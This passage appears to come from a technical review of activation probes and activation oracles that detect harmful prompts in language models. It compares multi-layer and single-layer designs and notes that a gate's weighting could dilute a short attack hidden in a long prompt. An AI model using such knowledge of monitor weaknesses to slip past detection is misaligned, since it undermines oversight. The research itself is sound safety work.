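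The learned gate's weights alone are weak evidence that several layers are needed. Meyoyan and Del Corro report that no single layer dominated, and that on toxic prompts the gate spread its weight over layers 17 to 28. The gate's formula makes some spreading unavoidable. It gives item $i$ a score $\tanh(w \cdot x_i)$, which lies between −1 and 1, and the weights are proportional to $e$ raised to that score. One layer can therefore count at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as another. With 29 vectors to combine (28 layers and the input embedding), no layer can get more than about 21% of the weight, even if it holds all the useful information. The same limit applies to tokens, so the gate would also dilute a short attack in a very long prompt.

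Suresh and colleagues compared their all-layer probe with single-layer probes, and it did better on average across datasets. In the LayerMix tests, which were all in-distribution, the same design scored 0.928, lower than an ordinary logistic regression on the middle layer.

The largest reported gain from extra layers under shift comes from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In preliminary results posted on a forum, oracles for Qwen3-4B that read six layers were 8.7 to 11.4 percentage points more accurate than one that read a single layer, averaged over seven tasks absent from training. The best six-layer oracle reached 76.4%. Reading three layers instead of one added about 7 points. The number of layers made little difference on the tasks used in training.

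An oracle is a whole language model, so the gain may not carry over to probes, which are small classifiers. The biggest improvements came on simple properties such as whether a text is in English, which early layers may represent best. The single-layer oracle read activations at 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's depth, and nobody tested whether one trained only on early layers would do as well.
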